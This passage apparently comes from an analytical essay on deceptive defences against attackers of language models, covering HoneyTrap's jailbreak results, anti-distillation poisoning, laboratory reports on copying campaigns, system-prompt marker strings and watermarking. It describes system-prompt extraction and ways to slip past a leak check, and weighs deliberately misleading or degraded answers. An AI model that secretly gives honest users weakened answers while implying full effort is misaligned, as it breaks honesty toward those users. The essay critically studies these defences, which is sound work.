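| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

HoneyTrap clearly reduced successful attacks on Gemini and probably did on Llama, but the differences on the two GPT models could easily be chance. In a check by human judges, attacks succeeded in 6 per cent of conversations with HoneyTrap. They succeeded about as often with two defences that don't use deception, at 6 per cent when the model was told to put safety above helpfulness and 5 per cent when it was reminded to behave responsibly. HoneyTrap's clearest advantage is therefore that it produces more misleading replies, which matters only if misleading an attacker is worth something in itself.

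The test can't show whether it is, because the attackers' messages came from a prepared set and no attacker read the replies. A conversation could even count as both misled and successful. A score of 2 also means a language model recognised the reply as misleading. Automated jailbreak programs often use a language model to judge whether they have succeeded, so they could also recognise the reply as misleading and treat it like a refusal.

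Li and colleagues measure the attacker's effort as the average number of tokens used in a conversation. On GPT-3.5, HoneyTrap raised this by 39 to 62 per cent compared with the other defences. They also claim that attackers used 19.8 times as many resources, but don't explain why this figure is so much larger. They fixed the number of messages, so a higher token count mostly reflects longer replies, and they instruct the Misdirection Controller to give excessive detail. The defender has to pay for those tokens too, and for the extra agents. HoneyTrap takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to reply, which would hardly trouble an attacker.

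To test how HoneyTrap affects ordinary users, Li and colleagues ran 100 harmless conversations on subjects such as mathematics, coding and writing. Average quality scores ranged from 7.06 for Llama to 8.39 for GPT-3.5. They conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't make answers worse, but they don't report scores for the same models without it, or how many honest users received a misleading reply. Mathematics questions are also an easy test, because few of them resemble an attack.

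The paper's own examples show how hard it can be to tell an attack from a harmless request. It treats a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless, but its main example of an attack leads up to an article accusing a US president of addiction. HoneyTrap gave the first message of this attack a 9 per cent probability of being malicious, and the third a 55 per cent probability. A history student could have sent the third message, which mentions leaders whose impairments affected major decisions and asks whether people should learn from those cases.

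### Spoiling the answers that copiers collect

Someone who copies a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, may not need to break any of the original model's rules. Researchers began studying how to spoil such copies when most of the models at risk were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a wall a 70 per cent chance of showing a crack, 25 per cent a stain and 5 per cent a shadow. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) changed such numbers within a set limit to push the training of a copy that learns from them in the wrong direction. The defender can keep "crack" at the top, so an honest user who needs only the most likely category loses nothing. However, an attacker who trains the copy using only the top category avoids much of the damage.

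In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) made a classifier give wrong predictions only for inputs unlike those it was built for, because people trying to copy it usually lacked its training data and sent other inputs. This reduced the copies' accuracy by up to 40 per cent and the classifier's accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5 per cent.

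Neither method transfers easily to a general-purpose language model. Honest users ask such a model about almost anything, so an unusual question is weak evidence of copying. The product is also the text itself, which has no spare numbers a defender can alter without affecting the reader. A defender can still alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Savani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Antidistillation Sampling*, and the models they trained on the altered reasoning were less accurate as a result.

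Copying now happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic recognised the campaigns more from the volume and patterns of requests across accounts than from the wording of any one request. These patterns included near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

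Some people who try to copy a model want its hidden reasoning, which they can use to train another model to work through problems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

The same month, American security agencies recommended a form of deception. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and advises American laboratories to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning,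 and variations in style. All three can leave the answer true. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a copier would then switch to another route.

How many honest people this affects depends on how sure a laboratory has to be that a request is malicious. The advisory's summary applies the advice to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says it covers requests judged malicious with high confidence. Heavy use alone is poor evidence, because companies and open-source groups also distil models in legitimate research (Johnson, 2026, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

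Laboratories have since reported large reductions in copying:

- Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.
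- OpenAI's internal tests show attempts to extract reasoning succeeding 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

Restricting access to reasoning is hardening, so Anthropic's result is not evidence that deception works. Anthropic's figure also excludes any copying the company failed to recognise.

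No laboratory appears to have confirmed giving false answers to people who try to copy its model. The closest known case is an option called "fake_tools" in Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Security Deep Dive*, an unofficial analysis, the option sends Anthropic's server a request to add definitions of tools that don't exist, so that a model trained on the recorded exchanges learns to call them. The program's code contains only the request, so it doesn't show what the server does. Summarizer's *Anti-Distillation Mechanisms* collects comments from programmers who pointed out that an accidental leak of the code exposed the option and destroyed the secrecy it relied on. A copier who knows about the fake tools can try to filter them out.

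### Marker strings in system prompts

The premise that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy does hold for an assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern it. The engineering firm can plant a marker there.

1. The firm generates a random string of 16 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and adds it to the system prompt as a meaningless reference number.
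2. A program checks every answer for the string before the client sees it.
3. If the string appears, the program withholds the answer and alerts staff.
4. Staff also search the web for the string from time to time. If each version of the prompt has its own string, a match shows which version leaked.

There are 16¹⁶ possible strings, or about 18 billion billion, so a given one will practically never turn up by chance, and the model never needs it for an honest answer. The alarm proves only that the prompt has leaked, not that the client meant any harm, since many people ask an assistant to repeat its instructions out of curiosity.

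The check is easy to get around. An attacker can ask for the instructions in French and without reference numbers, or have the model spell them backwards, much as a hijacked agent can disguise a stolen key. Not finding the marker is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is still secret, and the firm shouldn't put real passwords or client details in it. But a marker has almost no effect on honest users, because it doesn't change the answers they get.

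### The honest user who gets a false answer

False answers do cost honest users something. Suppose a share q of the people a filter flags are honest. A refusal does each of them harm h, while a false answer does the larger harm H. Let B be the extra benefit of deceiving an attacker instead of refusing. Deception is the better choice only if

(1 − q)B > q(H − h)

q can be large even when the filter is accurate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 from copiers, and the filter catches 900 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags 999 honest requests, so q is about 53 per cent and B must be at least 1.1 times H − h. Anthropic blocks flagged requests and may still charge for them. This is annoying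 for honest customers, but they at least know that something went wrong and can complain.

The benefit B is mostly unmeasured. Of the four effects, detection has been measured, for example with Anthropic's filters, but it doesn't require false answers. Li and colleagues counted tokens for delay and misleading-looking replies for diversion, but they didn't measure how much time attackers lost or how many believed the replies. The experiments on copying, with classifiers and with altered reasoning, measured damage to the copies, which is a kind of diversion. Deterrence has only been argued for. The agencies hope that poorer answers will make copying less worthwhile, but they don't show that anyone has stopped copying because of them.

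Deception also conflicts with the rules laboratories set for their models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. It may decline a request without giving reasons, but it should be open about declining and shouldn't pass off a weakened answer as a full one. The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes honesty and transparency among its five values. Earlier editions told models not to give a deliberately worse answer while implying it was their best.

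HoneyTrap's instructions are hard to reconcile with either document. The agencies' advice is a milder case because a shallow answer can still be true, but the user would wrongly take it for the model's full effort. A laboratory could have a separate program alter the model's answers and argue that the documents govern only the model, but this would make no difference to the architect, who sees only the final answer.

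Secret changes can also affect people whom no filter has flagged. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers without being told. It also reports that the advisory says laboratories should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes. But a laboratory can inform only the researchers it knows about, and an independent researcher probing a model's limits may look just like an attacker.

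### Deceiving only confirmed attackers

Defenders of deception can reply that a laboratory should use it only on confirmed attackers, which would make q very small. The router that moved web attackers to a copy of an application worked this way, waiting until they did something like using a fake credential. Few acts in a chat window are as clear as that, but the engineering firm could create one by planting a fake password in the system prompt. A client who gets the assistant to reveal the password may just be curious, but one who then tries it on the firm's login page is almost certainly an attacker.

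*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes confirming a suspicion that a user is an attacker during the conversation, by sending bait that encourages an attacker to reveal more. It rates bait on how valuable it looks to an attacker, which should be high, and on how much usable dangerous information it contains, which should be low. The paper reports no large-scale measurements, so it's unclear how often an honest user would take the bait.

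A laboratory that suspects an account is being used to copy its model can look for confirmation in payment records and coordinated traffic. But honest people may also be using a confirmed account. Anthropic found that one reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic had altered the answers to those accounts, the unrelated customers would have received altered answers too.

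Once a laboratory has confirmed that an attacker is using an account, it could close the account instead of giving deceptive answers. The best argument against closing it is that resellers replace closed accounts quickly, whereas a copier who suspects nothing may keep paying for poor training data. But the advisory also reports that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so the deception may not last long.

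### Markers that leave the answer true

A laboratory that wants to avoid giving false answers can watermark its true ones instead. A watermark slightly changes how a model chooses between words that would serve about equally well. For example, a secret rule could divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model could favour one half. In ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 would come from the favoured half. A text with 130 would be strong evidence of the watermark, because fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would have that many by chance.

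Some of this preference survives in a model trained on the marked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can be detected with high confidence in an open-weight model even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. An honest user who receives a marked answer gets correct information in slightly different words, so mistaking that user for a copier does almost no harm. The laboratory could even mark every answer so that it need not guess anyone's intent.

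A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a model, and a copier can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them. The laboratory can also look for traces of the watermark only after the copier has trained a model and made it available.
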